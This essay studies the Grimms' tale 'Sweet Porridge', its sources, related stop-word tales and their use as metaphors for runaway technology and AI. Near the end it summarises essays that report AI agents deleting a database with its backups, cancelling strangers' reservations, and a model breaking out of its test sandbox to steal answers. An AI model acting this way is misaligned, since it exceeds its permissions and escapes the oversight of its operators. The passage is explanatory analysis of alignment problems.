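# Sweet Porridge: the Grimms' magic pot as a parable about systems that cannot be switched off

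## The tale and where it came from

"Sweet Porridge" ("Der süße Brei") is a German fairy tale about a pot that cooks on command and floods a town because the woman who started it does not know how to stop it. Jacob and Wilhelm Grimm first published it in 1815. It is number 103 in their *Kinder- und Hausmärchen* (Children's and Household Tales), so scholars call it KHM 103. English readers may know it as "The Magic Porridge Pot". The German text is only a little over two hundred words long.

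The story belongs to a family of tales about magic that someone can start but cannot stop. Writers who worry about machines, and lately about artificial intelligence, have often used these tales, but nearly always the famous one, the sorcerer's apprentice, rather than the magic pot. Whether the pot would suit their purpose as well depends on the details of the story, and in one place on a single word.

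### The plot

A poor girl lives alone with her mother, and they have run out of food. The Grimms call the girl "fromm", which Margaret Hunt's 1884 translation of *Sweet Porridge* renders as "good" and the folklorist D. L. Ashliman's more recent version as "pious". She goes out into the forest and meets an old woman, who already knows about her trouble and gives her a little pot. If the girl says "Töpfchen, koche" ("Cook, little pot"), the pot will cook sweet millet porridge. It will stop when she says the tale's stop word, "Töpfchen, steh" ("Stop, little pot", though "steh" literally means "stand").

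The girl takes the pot home, and that is the end of hunger in the house. Mother and daughter eat porridge whenever they like.

One day, when the girl is out, her mother gives the first command. The pot cooks and her mother eats until she is full, but when she wants it to stop, she does not know the word. The porridge spills over the rim and fills the kitchen, the rest of the house, the next house and then the street, as if to feed the whole world. Nobody knows what to do. The Grimms tell the first half of the tale in the past tense and switch to the present for this part, a storyteller's device that both English translators drop.

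When only one house in the town is still free of porridge, the child comes home and says the stop word. The Grimms write that she "spricht nur" ("just says") it. The pot stops, and anyone who wants to get back into town has to eat their way through.

Nobody dies or is punished, and the old woman never returns to explain herself or take back her gift. The pot never breaks down either. It responds correctly each time someone speaks one of its two commands, and the whole disaster takes place between the command to start and the command to stop.

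### "Did not know" and "forgot"

The plot depends on the clause "aber sie weiß das Wort nicht" ("but she does not know the word"), which appears in the final German text of the Grimms' *Der süße Brei*. Hunt and Ashliman both translate it faithfully. Geller's simplified German version, also titled *Der süße Brei* and prepared for the Goethe-Institut in Warsaw, uses a different verb for knowing ("sie kannte das Wort nicht") but keeps the meaning.

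Many people remember the story differently, believing that the mother forgot the words. Wanda Gág, an American children's author and illustrator, retold the tale in a 1947 book, and Waggener (2024), in *The Sweet Porridge*, a catalogue entry at the University of Colorado, writes that the mother "could not remember the words". Specialists make the same change. In the Dutch fairy-tale lexicon *Van Aladdin tot Zwaan kleef aan* (Dekker, van der Kooi and Meder, 1997), Jurjen van der Kooi's entry on this group of tales says that the mother forgets the spell in the Grimms' text. Just before this, he retells a rhymed version from a Frisian almanac for 1908, in which a widow owns the pot and her small daughter tries it alone and forgets the command. That version could have influenced how he remembered the Grimms' tale.

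Saying that the mother forgot the word, rather than that she never knew it, changes what went wrong. If she forgot, somebody had taught her properly, and a note beside the stove would have saved the town. If she never knew the word, the mistake came before the flood, when she learned to start the pot but not to stop it, and trying to remember could not have helped.

In the German, the mother does not know the word, which would be true whether she had forgotten it or never learned it. Two details suggest that she never learned it. First, a German speaker who meant that she had forgotten it would normally add "mehr" (any more), as in "sie weiß das Wort nicht mehr". The Grimms use "mehr" in the opening sentence, where the girl and her mother have "nichts mehr zu essen" (nothing left to eat), but not when they write about the word. Second, the old woman gives the two commands to the girl in the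 forest, when the mother is not there, and the Grimms include no scene in which the girl passes them on.

There is also a decent case that the mother had every chance to learn the command that stops the pot. She knows the command that starts it, so she must have picked that up somehow. If she and her daughter ate porridge whenever they liked, someone must have stopped the pot in that house many times, very likely within her hearing. Perhaps she learned the second command and forgot it, or perhaps she only listened for the one that produced food. The Grimms do not explain why she doesn't know it, and a careful retelling should not add a reason.

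The mother has permission to stop the pot, but she does not know the word, and her daughter, the only person who could supply it, is out. The pot starts for the mother as readily as for the girl, and nothing in the text suggests that the stop word would have failed if the mother had said it. The Grimms use the verb "wissen" (to know) three times in this very short text: the old woman knows the girl's misery, the mother does not know the word, and no one in the flooded street knows what to do.

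### From Kassel to the final edition

Van der Kooi traces the tale to Kassel in 1813, where the Grimms got it from Henriette Dorothea Wild, who later married Wilhelm. The brothers' own note gives the source only as "From Hesse". The story appeared in 1815 in the second volume of their first edition. The Berlin State Library's record of that printing, *Vom süßen Brei* (1815), lists it as number 17. Later editions numbered the tales continuously across both volumes, which made it number 103.

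Seven editions came out in the brothers' lifetime, the last in 1857. Wilhelm rewrote many of the tales heavily but hardly changed this one. In *Sweet Porridge*, Donald Sauter compared the German texts of 1815 and 1857 word by word and found mostly changes in spelling and punctuation. The title changed from "Vom süßen Brei" ("Of Sweet Porridge") to "Der süße Brei". The dish changed from "Hirschenbrei" to "Hirsenbrei". Both mean millet porridge, although the first would now make a German reader think of venison. The command "koch!" became "koche", and the exclamation marks were dropped.

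The largest revision is in the last sentence. In 1815, the townspeople had to eat their way through if "they" wanted to return to the town. By 1857, "they" had become "whoever," which makes the ending sound less like a report of one event and more like a rule of the town.

The clause about the word is the same in both editions. That matters for the argument over forgetting, because the Grimms had forty-two years to write that the mother forgot the word, and in 1857 she still did not know it. The printed texts don't show whose phrase it was. Wild may have told it that way, or one of the brothers may have chosen the wording when he wrote the story down.

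### The tale type

Folklorists classify stories like this one by *tale type*, a numbered class of folktales that share a recognizable plot, though their characters and props may differ from country to country. The standard catalogue is the Aarne–Thompson–Uther index, or ATU. Antti Aarne of Finland began it, the American Stith Thompson enlarged it, and Hans-Jörg Uther published a thorough revision in 2004. Two tales having the same number does not prove that one descends from the other.

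"Sweet Porridge" is ATU 565, the magic mill. In this type an object produces food or salt on command, and someone who cannot stop it starts it. It may seem odd to file a pot under mills, but the mills are in the majority. Ashliman (2008), in *Why the Sea Is Salty*, gathers tales of the type from Iceland, Norway, Denmark, Germany and the Philippines, all of them explaining the salt in seawater. The porridge pot gets only a link at the foot of the page, with the comment that it resembles the mills except that it makes nothing but porridge. (The Philippine tale has no magic mill in it at all, only a giant building with bricks of salt, so the filing can be fairly loose.)

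Van der Kooi divides the type into two branches. The seawater branch is more widespread and is centered in Scandinavia. The other, which he calls "potje kook" ("cook, little pot"), is centered in Central Europe. The Grimms' text is its best-loved example, partly because it appeared in school readers. The type is found across Europe, the Middle East and East Asia, and occasionally in Africa and the Americas. Despite this wide distribution, van der Kooi thinks it looks recent. Nearly every recorded version dates from the last two centuries, and the one clear exception, in a medieval Icelandic text, has a mill instead of a pot.

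His survey also bears on whether the mother forgot the stop word or never learned it. In many versions from the pot's own branch, a thief steals the pot and gets into trouble because he has overheard only the command that makes it cook. If that is the common form of the plot, a mother who never learned the stop word fits the family of tales well, and one who forgot it is something of a variation. This inference rests on related tales, though, and the mother in KHM 103 is not a thief, so she may have learned the starting command quite differently.

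### A story about plenty

The Grimms' note on the tale is nearly all about food, which will surprise a modern reader looking for a moral about runaway devices. They identify the story as the ancient fable of the pitcher that never runs dry, which only the perfectly innocent can use, and compare it to an Indian tale of a pan that cooks food endlessly from a single grain of rice. They explain that porridge, like bread, is so simple and old a food that it can stand for nourishment of every kind, and cite a line in Aristophanes' comedy *The Frogs* in support. They also recall a custom from Thuringia, in central Germany, where people used to eat millet porridge at Shrovetide, just before Lent, believing they would then lack nothing for the rest of the year.

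The endless supply never goes wrong in these parallels. The Grimms also mention the sorcerer's apprentice and a Norwegian tale of a magic mill, but they do not discuss the difficulty of stopping the magic in either. They seem to have read "Sweet Porridge" primarily as a hungry person's wish.

The Grimms' remark about innocence suits the girl, who is "fromm" and receives the gift, but it does not fit the rest of the tale well. If only the perfectly innocent could work the pot, it should either have stayed cold when the mother spoke to it or, if she counted as innocent, have obeyed her in everything. Instead it starts at her command and she cannot stop it. The scene of the girl's return gives some support to the idea that only the innocent child can end the flood, but the Grimms' own sentence gives a plainer cause, unrelated to virtue, which is that the mother does not know the word.

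Van der Kooi also starts from food. He argues that tales of this group appeal to a universal longing for material security and enough to eat, and then keep that longing within bounds with the moral that greed does not pay. His account of the longing agrees with the Grimms. The moral fits the versions with a thief, who is usually rich and often a jealous brother who earlier refused to help. It fits KHM 103 badly, because the mother is poor, the pot belongs to her household, and she tries to stop it as soon as she has had enough.

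The ending, too, comes from the literature of abundance. Van der Kooi connects it with the mountain of rice porridge in tales of Luilekkerland, the Dutch name for Cockaigne, a land where food is everywhere and nobody works. The Grimms' townspeople have to eat their way home, much as travelers to Cockaigne have to eat their way in. This is a nuisance for them, but also fairly comic in a story that began with hunger. A University of Munich website on storytelling in schools still lists the tale under nonsense stories and wish stories.

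So the warning about stopping is a later emphasis. Neither the Grimms in their note nor van der Kooi in his entry treats it as the point of the tale. Making it the point shifts the focus from the gift to the flood, but there are good grounds for that in the text, since more than half of its words come after the girl has gone out.

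## The sorcerer's apprentice, the salt mill and other versions of the pot

Stories about magic that won't stop are much older than the Grimms' tale. The oldest known one, about a pestle, comes from *Philopseudes* ("The Lover of Lies"), which the satirist Lucian wrote in Greek around AD 150.

### The pestle and the broom

*The Sorcerer's Apprentice* (Ashliman, 2008) gives the episode in English. Eucrates, the narrator, traveled in Egypt as a young man with Pancrates, a magician said to have spent twenty-three years underground learning from the goddess Isis. Wherever they stopped, Pancrates would take a broom, a pestle or the bar of a door, dress it and say a spell, and it would fetch water, shop and cook. A second spell turned it back into wood. Pancrates taught his companion everything except this magic, so Eucrates hid in a dark place and overheard the first spell, which was only three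 syllables long.

The next day, while Pancrates was out, Eucrates set the pestle to carrying water. When the jar was full he told it to stop and be a pestle again, but it kept going until the house was awash. He cut it in two with an axe, and each half picked up a jar. Pancrates came back, ended the magic and then disappeared without a word. Eucrates admits that he could still start a pestle but not stop it. One of his listeners calls the story nonsense, which is roughly Lucian's own view of such tales.

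Johann Wolfgang von Goethe turned Eucrates' story into a ballad, *Der Zauberlehrling* ("The Sorcerer's Apprentice"), in 1797, replacing the pestle with a broom. Carl Loewe later set it to music. Eucrates failed because he never heard the second spell, but Goethe's apprentice forgets it. He boasts that he has noted his master's words and methods, and only when the bath is full does he cry, "Hab' ich doch das Wort vergessen!" ("I've forgotten the word!"). He calls the broom spiteful and a creature from hell, although it has only carried water as he asked. He splits it, which leaves him with two brooms, and shouts for his master, who sends both into the corner and adds that only the old master may call them out.

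The apprentice is much better known than the mother in KHM 103, and the turning point of his story is that he forgets the word. That may be one reason people remember her as having forgotten the word too, though this is a guess.

Folklorists call this tale type ATU 325*, the sorcerer's apprentice, and the versions in Ashliman's collection vary widely. In an English version, a pupil reads from his master's unlocked book and raises Beelzebub, who threatens to strangle him unless he sets a task. The boy blurts out an order to water a geranium. By the time the master remembers the book and gets home, the water is up to the boy's chin. In a Russian version, a soldier's visitor reads a magic book and fills the room with demons demanding work. They finish each job in minutes. Unusually for a beginner, he eventually works out for himself how to send them away, by reading the book from end to beginning.

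The closest of these to the porridge pot is Scottish. Some tailors are working at a farm in Deloraine, and at breakfast the milk runs low. An apprentice follows the farmer's wife and sees her turn a pin in the wall to make milk pour out, then turn it again to stop it. At noon he tries it himself. The milk comes, but he can't stop it, even though he has watched her do it. When she returns, she tells the tailors that they have drained every cow along the Yarrow valley. The apparently free milk came from the neighbors, whereas nobody in "Sweet Porridge" asks where the millet comes from.

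### The salt mill

The mill tales belong to the same tale type as the pot, ATU 565. In the Norwegian version, which Ashliman reprints, a poor man trades the devil a side of bacon for a hand mill that will grind anything, and an old woodcutter outside hell teaches him to use it. His rich brother buys the mill for three hundred dollars, but the poor man deliberately doesn't explain how it works. The rich brother orders herrings and broth, nearly drowns in his parlor, and pays another three hundred dollars to have his brother take the mill back. Later a skipper buys it for many thousands and hurries away before the owner can change his mind, without asking how to handle it. At sea he orders salt, and the ship sinks under the load with the mill still grinding.

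In other versions the mill is stolen. In the Danish one, a sailor spies on the boy Hans through a hole in the cabin door and the crew throws Hans overboard, but the spy has not caught the exact command for stopping the mill. In a Dutch version from a Groningen almanac for 1916, which van der Kooi retells in the lexicon by Dekker and colleagues, the owner turns the mill to the left to start it and to the right to stop it. The steersman, watching through a hole he has bored, sees only how to start it. In the German version, a ship's captain beats the boy until he explains how to start the mill, but does not think to ask how to stop it. In an Irish telling, *How the Sea Became Salty*, the poor brother who lends out the mill is at fault, because he forgets to pass on the words for stopping it.

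In the Danish, Dutch and German versions, the thieves have just pushed the only person who could have saved them into the sea, whereas in KHM 103 the person who could help has only gone out.

The German captain also tries hardest to stop the mill by force. Saying that he has enough does nothing, and when he tries to throw the mill overboard, it knocks him to the floor. Finally he chops it to bits with his sword, and every bit becomes a little mill grinding salt. The storyteller adds that even the right command would be useless now, because the mills lie too deep to hear it.

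### The mill that women turned

A much older mill appears in the Old Norse "Song of Grotti", which *Grottasöngr* (Tolley, 2008) describes as a work song in 24 stanzas, chanted by two giant maidens. The song survives in manuscripts of the Edda of Snorri Sturluson, the Icelandic scholar who died in 1241. The legendary Danish king Fróði has two millstones that grind out whatever the person turning them names, but nobody in Denmark is strong enough to turn them. So he buys the maidens, Fenja and Menja, in Sweden and orders them to grind out gold, peace and happiness. He lets them rest no longer than a cuckoo stays quiet or a song lasts.

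*Gróttasöngr* prints the poem beside a literal English version. In the poem, they begin by wishing the king wealth and soft beds. Then they say that he chose them for their strength and looks and never asked about their family, who are giants. They foretell that an army will burn his hall, and they grind harder and harder until the frame breaks and the stone splits in two.

In Snorri's prose introduction, the women grind out the army themselves. The mill survives in this version, and a sea-king named Mýsingr kills Fróði, carries off the mill and the women, and sets them to grinding salt. At midnight they ask whether he has had enough. He tells them to keep going, and soon his ship sinks. Van der Kooi thinks the salt was probably a later addition to the story.

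Both masters in this story could have stopped the mill. Fróði could have let the women rest on any evening, and when they ask Mýsingr whether he has enough salt, he tells them to keep grinding. The danger comes from workers with a grievance and masters who always want more. The Grimms' pot has no grievance, and the mother wants it to stop as soon as she is full. Grotti is the oldest relative of "Sweet Porridge" in its tale type, but it is one of the least similar in why the grinding doesn't stop.

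### Other pots

The rhymed Frisian version of 1908 reverses the Grimms' roles. The small daughter forgets the command, and her mother stops the pot when she comes home. By then the rice porridge has followed the girl out of the house and over the fields. In the tale, a mountain of it still stands at a place called Wieje-Waaije for anyone who is hungry.

The Grimms leave open whether the mother has ever heard the words that stop the pot, but in the fuller Czech version by the poet and folktale collector Karel Jaromír Erben, she has. Frías Conde (2008), in *Hrnečku, vař! Pota, coce!*, prints Erben's text beside a Galician translation. A girl gives her whole lunch to a beggar woman, who rewards her with a pot and warns her not to forget what to say. At home the girl tells her mother what happened, then starts the pot in front of her and stops it with "Hrnečku, dost!" ("Enough, little pot!").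 Later, alone and hungry, the mother starts the pot, goes to fetch a bowl and spoon, and comes back to find porridge running off the table. Erben writes that she forgot what to say. She claps the bowl over the pot, but it falls off and breaks, and she retreats to the attic, complaining about what that wretched girl has brought home. The daughter, back late from selling eggs in town, stops the pot, and the peasants coming home from work have to eat their way across the village green.

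Václav Bedřich's animated film of Erben's tale is sometimes dated 1963, but the archive record, Národní filmový archiv's *Hrnečku vař!* (1953), and Filmový přehled's *Animated Fairy-Tales of Václav Bedřich* both date it to 1953. The earlier date helps explain the film, because the screenwriter had to meet the ideological requirements of Czechoslovakia in the early 1950s. Landowners grow fat on cakes while an old woman begs for bread. The porridge drives the landowners out of the village, and the poor share the food. The flood is no longer an accident, and the villagers are in no great hurry to end it. Bedřich told the story with only drawings and music, even though its plot depends on a missing word.

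The best-known American version is Tomie dePaola's picture book *Strega Nona* (1975). According to Mental Floss, his editor suggested that he retell a favorite folktale from childhood, and he chose the porridge pot. He changed the porridge to pasta and replaced the mother with a helper who resembles the sorcerer's apprentice. As FreshPlans' *Strega Nona Lesson Plans* (2021) summarizes the plot, the witch Strega Nona hires Big Anthony and tells him not to touch the pot while she is away. He starts it anyway to impress neighbors who didn't believe him. He has memorized her verses but has not seen her blow the three kisses needed to stop the pot.

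| Story | Who starts the magic | Why that person cannot stop it | What people try | Who ends it | What damage stays |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lucian's pestle | Eucrates, in secret | Overheard only the first spell | Plain orders, then an axe | Pancrates | A flooded house and a lost teacher |
| Goethe's broom | The apprentice | Forgot the word | Plain orders, then an axe | The master | A flooded house |
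| Norwegian quern | A skipper who bought it | Left without asking | Turning it every way | Nobody | A lost ship and a salt sea |
| Danish mill | Sailors who stole it | Missed the exact command | Telling it to stop | Nobody | A drowned crew and a salt sea |
| German mill | A captain who took it | Never asked | Plain words, throwing it overboard, a sword | Nobody | A lost ship and a salt sea |
| Grotti, in Snorri's prose | Fróði, then Mýsingr | Does not want to | Nothing | Nobody | A dead king, a lost ship and a salt sea |
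| "Sweet Porridge" | The mother | Does not know the word; no reason given | Nothing | The daughter | Porridge in every house but one |
| Frisian pot | The small daughter | Forgot the word | Running away | The mother | A mountain of rice porridge |
| Erben's pot | The mother | Forgot the word | A bowl over the pot | The daughter | A hill of porridge on the green |
| *Strega Nona* | Big Anthony | Missed the three kisses | The verse without the kisses | Strega Nona | Pasta, which he has to eat |

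### Blame and force

Most of the people in the second column have done something wrong before the magic starts. Eucrates eavesdrops, Goethe's apprentice waits until his master has left, the sailors murder a boy, and Big Anthony disobeys an order. The obvious lesson is to leave other people's magic alone. That would have saved all of them, but it's no use to the mother in KHM 103, who is using her own household's pot to make dinner. Erben's mother and the Frisian girl are in the same position, though the thieves in other versions of the pot are not.

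The fourth column lists failed attempts. Eucrates and the apprentice use an axe and get twice as much water, and the captain uses a sword and gets a shipload of mills. Erben's mother loses a bowl. In the Grimms' tale, nobody touches the pot. Smashing it might have ended the flood or multiplied it, and readers who feel sure it would have multiplied are probably thinking of the broom in the apprentice's story.

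Plain speech fails too. Eucrates tells the pestle exactly what he wants, but it responds only to a formula. Goethe's apprentice shouts "Stehe! stehe!" ("Stand! stand!") at the broom, using the same verb that stops the Grimms' pot. The mother might have stopped the pot by luck, since this is the first thing a German speaker would think of shouting, but the Grimms don't report that she shouted anything.

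### How fast the porridge rises

None of these tales gives a rate for the flood. The Grimms' porridge fills one house, then the next, then the whole street, which sounds as if it is speeding up, but they don't say how long this takes. Erben is a little more definite: his pot fills before a person could count to ten, and the escaped porridge grows faster the more of it there is.

The difference between steady and accelerating growth is easy to underestimate. In an invented example, a town has 100 houses. If the porridge fills one house an hour, it fills the town in 100 hours, or just over four days. If the number of houses filled each hour doubles (1, 2, 4 and so on), 63 are full after six hours and the whole town is full in under seven.

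After five hours of doubling, more than two-thirds of the houses are still dry, but the town has about an hour and a half left. In the Grimms' tale, the daughter comes home when one house remains. She would have an hour to give the command to stop at the steady rate, but less than a minute at the doubling rate, which fills 64 houses in the seventh hour.

Erben's details suggest that the porridge flows faster and faster. Suppose his little pot holds one liter and fills in ten seconds. At that pace it makes 360 liters an hour and would need more than four days to fill a single room of 40 cubic meters. Yet there is a hill of porridge on the green by evening, so the flow must have increased a great deal. A blow of the axe, by contrast, doubles the flow once, and it doubles again only if somebody keeps chopping.

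### Was Goethe's poem the source?

Xpress English, a website with stories for language teachers, states that Goethe's poem was "almost certainly" an earlier source of "Sweet Porridge". The dates allow this, since the poem appeared in 1797 and the Grimms collected their tale in 1813, in a country where Goethe was the most famous living writer. In both plots, the magic continues because someone lacks the word to stop it. The shared verb "steh" is weak evidence of a link, because it is such an ordinary way to say "stop" in German.

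The index gives the two stories different numbers, 325* and 565, which counts against the claim that the tale was made out of the poem but doesn't settle it. The plots are better evidence. Somebody adapting the poem would have had to drop its best-known parts, the master, the walking broom and the axe, and add a hungry child and an old woman's gift. Other tales of type 565 already contain similar elements. In the Danish tale, Hans gets his mill from his grandmother along with two commands, the second of which is "Stop, little mill".

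This argument has a gap. Nearly all the recorded tales of type 565 are later than Goethe's poem, and the early exception, Snorri's mill, has no missing stop word. These texts are therefore no evidence that the missing word was part of the mill and pot stories before 1797. But it was in Lucian more than sixteen hundred years earlier, and a storyteller could have taken it from there, directly or indirectly, rather than from Goethe. The poem may have had some influence, but "almost certainly" is far too strong.

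The Grimms did not say that their tale came from Goethe's poem, and they probably did not think so. In their note, in Hunt's translation of *Sweet Porridge*, they list the sorcerer's apprentice as a related legend and trace Goethe's version to Lucian. They had a reason to prefer this view, since they wanted ancient popular tradition and a tale borrowed from a recent poem would have embarrassed them. But they had clearly thought about the comparison. They say that nobody will ever equal the form Goethe gave the story, but complain that he does not bring out the deep myth beneath it and that its effect depends on the master's power to rule.

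The Grimms don't explain what they mean by the myth, but it is probably something like the pitcher of the innocent that opens their note. The second half of their complaint is easier to follow, because Goethe's poem ends with the master taking back control and reserving the magic for himself. "Sweet Porridge" has no such master, and a child who knows what to say stops the pot.

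## Who has used the pot and the broom as warnings about machines

Writers who want a folktale about runaway technology nearly always choose the apprentice and his broom, but the brain researcher Gerald Hüther and the television journalist Robert Burdy use the pot in their German book about information overload, *Wir informieren uns zu Tode* ("We Are Informing Ourselves to Death"). Hüther and Burdy (2022) begin the first part with "Sweet Porridge" and say that it already tells the story of today's global flood of information. Their title alludes to Neil Postman's *Amusing Ourselves to Death*, which attacked television in the 1980s.

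### The pot as the internet

Hüther and Burdy read the hungry girl as everyone who craves entertainment and distraction. The pot is the internet, a mouse click is the command to cook, and the old woman who gave the pot away is Zuckerberg, Gates or someone like them. In this reading, people grow fat and stupid on the porridge, and they can neither stop eating it nor turn off the source. Hüther and Burdy write that the command to stop the pot, "Töpfchen, steh!", stopped being enough long ago, and that swearing at Alexa, Amazon's voice assistant, doesn't help either. They put the number of emails sent worldwide each day at 330 billion.

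Their retelling differs from the Grimms' in several ways. The girl meets the old woman while begging in the streets of a town, not in the forest. The porridge floods the countryside as well as the town, and the girl returns just in time to save her mother and the world from death by porridge poisoning. In the Grimms' version, the worst anyone faces is having to eat a lot of porridge. The mother in the retelling also forgets the word that stops the pot, "Mutabor", which comes from another German story, Wilhelm Hauff's "Caliph Stork". In that story, a caliph turns himself into a bird and cannot remember how to turn back. Perhaps the forgetting was borrowed along with the word, though many people misremember the Grimms' mother as forgetting it without being influenced by Hauff.

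Hüther and Burdy then change the mother again, saying that she only supposedly forgot and had no interest in stopping the pot, because she had long since opened an online shop for the porridge. This is a sharp joke about internet companies, but it makes her a different character, more like King Fróði, who always wanted more from his mill.

Their remedy fits the tale less well. They say nobody needs a magic word, because the spell would break if people stopped consuming the porridge. But the Grimms' mother stops eating when she is full, before the flood begins, and the pot keeps cooking. The advice makes more sense for the internet, where companies supply what people click on, but even there, someone who puts down the phone protects only themselves.

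Even this book uses the broom before the pot. In the preface, Hüther and Burdy warn that people are coming to resemble the sorcerer's apprentice, and they offer to help readers find the magic word again. At the opening of the first part, however, they no longer treat a magic word as necessary.

The book discusses AI as the software that steers the information market on social media, but its passage about the pot concerns people's appetite for information, not shutting down an AI system. No well-known work on that problem uses the porridge pot as its example. Less prominent uses may well exist, especially in Czech and Russian, where the pot's commands are familiar. Russians say "Горшочек, не вари" ("Little pot, don't cook") when there is too much of something, and somebody has very probably said it about AI. In that wording, the stop command is just the starting command with "not" added, so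 the mother could have worked it out.

German critics of economic growth use another Grimm tale, "The Fisherman and His Wife", although growth looks like an even better subject for the pot. Reidenbach (2024) begins with this tale in *Das grenzenlose Selbst* ("The Limitless Self"), which argues that nobody has a right to today's level of prosperity. The teaching handbook *Endlich Wachstum!*, whose title can mean either "Growth at last!" or "Finite growth!", uses it to make people notice how far they have absorbed the idea of growth. The fisherman's wife keeps demanding more from a magic fish until she asks to be like God and ends up back in her hovel. She suits an argument about greed much better than the mother in KHM 103 does.

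### Wiener and literal-minded magic

One early use of the broom as a warning about learning machines came from Norbert Wiener, the American mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. In the second edition of his book *Cybernetics* (1961), he retold Goethe's story together with W. W. Jacobs's "The Monkey's Paw", in which a couple wish for two hundred pounds and receive it as compensation for their son's death. Wiener argued that learning machines, like the magic in such tales, carry out requests literally, so anyone who programs a machine to win a war must think hard about what counts as winning.

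The moral fits the monkey's paw better than the broom. The couple asked for money and left out a condition so obvious that they never thought of it. The apprentice got the bathwater he wanted, but he could not stop the work once the bath was full. Goethe's story includes a second spell that would have stopped it, which the boy has forgotten, though one could also call his wish badly stated because he should have asked for only one bath of water. Wiener left open whether the apprentice had forgotten the second spell, as in Goethe, or never learned it.

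Wiener had described the problem of stopping more directly a year earlier, in a *Science* article called "Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation". He was thinking of programs such as Arthur Samuel's checkers player, which had learned to beat the man who wrote it. He argued that people might be able to understand such a machine in principle and still understand it too late, just as a driver may see a wall and hit it before managing to brake. If a machine acts so fast and so irrevocably that nobody can interfere once it has started, Wiener wrote, we had better be quite sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire".

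Wiener asks for great care over a machine's purpose because he assumes that nobody will be able to correct it in time. If people can interrupt the machine, they can be less careful with the instruction. Of the writers in this section, only he makes speed central, and he connects it to the badly stated wish.

The porridge pot meets his condition for a different reason. The people in the flooded town can't interfere because they don't know the word that stops the pot. A slower flood would have helped only by giving the daughter more time to get home. The mother couldn't have followed his advice about purposes either, because the only order for making porridge is "cook", which can't specify an amount.

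### A machine with a master who profits

During the Hollywood strikes of 2023, an essay in the Claremont Review of Books used the broom as an image of AI, focusing mainly on the moment when the apprentice picks up the axe. It compared the fear that AI is already out of control to the hundreds of brooms that spring from the splinters of the first in Walt Disney's film *Fantasia* (1940). The apprentice has no way to stop the broom, and he makes the problem worse when he panics and resorts to force.

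The essay then adds a motive, much as Hüther and Burdy do with the mother's online shop. It notes that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, had attracted $13 billion from Microsoft, and that a sorcerer with that much at stake might have let the brooms destroy the world. Goethe's master has no such reason to hesitate. Both modern versions change the original story by supposing that the person who could stop the flood might prefer not to because of money. The essay advises against plugging in a future machine that has a mind but no conscience, which avoids the question of how to stop it.

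### A wish the user has not finished making

Researchers use the story too. Kevin Murphy's textbook-length *Reinforcement Learning: An Overview*, first posted in December 2024, uses the broom to introduce alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people want. In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error to collect as much of a numerical reward as it can, so the danger is a reward that leaves out something its designer cares about. The broom naturally stands for a badly stated wish here, as it did for Wiener.

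A group at MIT named a problem after the film *Fantasia*. In *Position: Alignment has a Fantasia Problem*, Jo, De Simone and colleagues (2026) argue that people often turn to an AI assistant before they know what they want. For example, someone with only a rough idea of an argument asks for an essay, and the assistant chooses the structure, tone and content and returns a finished one. In a "Fantasia interaction", the system treats the request as complete and acts on decisions the user has not yet made.

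On this account, a better-worded request would not help much, because the user has not finished forming an intention. Jo and colleagues give the example of a person who asks for advice on being more productive without realizing that the real problem is burnout. They describe three kinds of harm: the assistant may act before the user has formed a goal, leave the user satisfied with something that does no good in the long run, or give a first answer that sets the direction of all the user's later thinking.

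They also doubt that clarifying questions are enough, because asking what a user meant assumes the user meant something definite. In a small, informal comparison, they tried two systems designed to ask or collaborate before answering. CollabLLM often produced polished work too early, while Star-Gate tended to ask generic questions that delayed useful help. They propose that an assistant should work out what kind of task it has and how far along the user is, then decide how much to do. For example, it would ask a writer with no outline about the main ideas, but might produce a draft for a writer with a full outline.

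The argument is plausible, but the broom is an odd symbol for it. Jo and colleagues say that Mickey Mouse, who plays the apprentice, enchants the broom to clean his master's room. In the film he enchants it to carry water because he is tired of carrying the buckets himself. If the job had been cleaning, the flood would show that the broom had misunderstood it, but here the broom just carries water for too long. Mickey also knows quite definitely what he wants, as does the mother in "Sweet Porridge", and no amount of help with her thinking would have given her the word that stops the pot.

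### Genies, golems and brooms

The computer security writer Bruce Schneier and the computer scientist Barath Raghavan treat the broom as a kind of genie. Their *Why AI Needs a "Genie Coefficient"* (July 2026) proposes a measure of the gap between what a person asks an AI agent to do and what the agent does. An agent is a system that takes actions by itself, such as sending email or spending money. The measure's name is a pun on the Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure inequality.

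They distinguish two ways an agent can fail its user. In the first, it takes a request literally and delivers something the user never meant, as when it responds to a request for coffee by buying a coffee plantation. They name this after Dionysus, the god who gave King Midas his golden touch. In the second, the agent delivers exactly what the user wanted but does harm in the process, as when it breaks into an airline's database to book a seat on a full flight. They name this after the golem, the clay guardian of Jewish legend, and include the apprentice's broom in the same category.

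That is a better place for the broom than among the literal-minded wishes, but the comparison is still inexact. The agent that hacks the airline does its damage while pursuing its goal, whereas the broom and the pot do theirs after reaching it, when the bath is full and the mother has eaten. The golem is closer to the pot in one respect, since in the version that Schneier and Raghavan use, someone stops it by erasing a word from its forehead.

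Schneier and Raghavan test agents by what a reasonable person would take a request to mean. If a system betrays that meaning, they conclude, the misconduct is the system's and not the user's. Chris Heinz, a reader who commented on the essay, objected that people who choose an unreliable tool are answerable for the results, like a builder who uses steel with a known tendency to collapse. The mother in KHM 103 is a good test case for this disagreement. No reasonable person would take "cook" as an order to fill the street, so she would not be to blame under Schneier and Raghavan's rule. Heinz might reply that she started the pot without knowing how to stop it. That reply has some force only if she knew she couldn't stop it, and the Grimms don't say whether she did.

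By September, Schneier and Raghavan had moved closer to the problem of stopping. In *AIs as Modern Genies*, they observe that ordinary software usually fails by freezing or crashing, whereas AI agents increasingly fail by continuing to do something the user doesn't want. The pot fails in the same way, but the essay's opening cases are mostly about bad methods. One agent hit a snag in a routine task and deleted a company's database along with the backups. Another got its user into a full gym class by cancelling other people's reservations. In a third case, an OpenAI model taking a hacking test broke out of its isolated environment and into another company to steal the answers. A stop command might have limited the damage if anyone had been watching, but Schneier and Raghavan think the main fault is the gap between the wish as stated and the wish as intended. They treat speed as secondary,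 and say that AI has mainly changed how quickly the wish comes true and how few people have to agree to it first.

### Why the broom is better known

The simplest explanation for why the broom became the standard warning about machines is that its story was retold in music and film. The Claremont Review of Books essay traces it from Goethe's poem to Paul Dukas's orchestral piece of 1897 and then to Disney, who set the story to Dukas's music and gave the lead to Mickey Mouse. This explanation is an inference, but a fairly safe one. Jo and colleagues name their problem after the film rather than the poem, and a reader who commented on the September essay about genies had seen *Fantasia* when very young and remembered only the apprentice watching the room fill with water.

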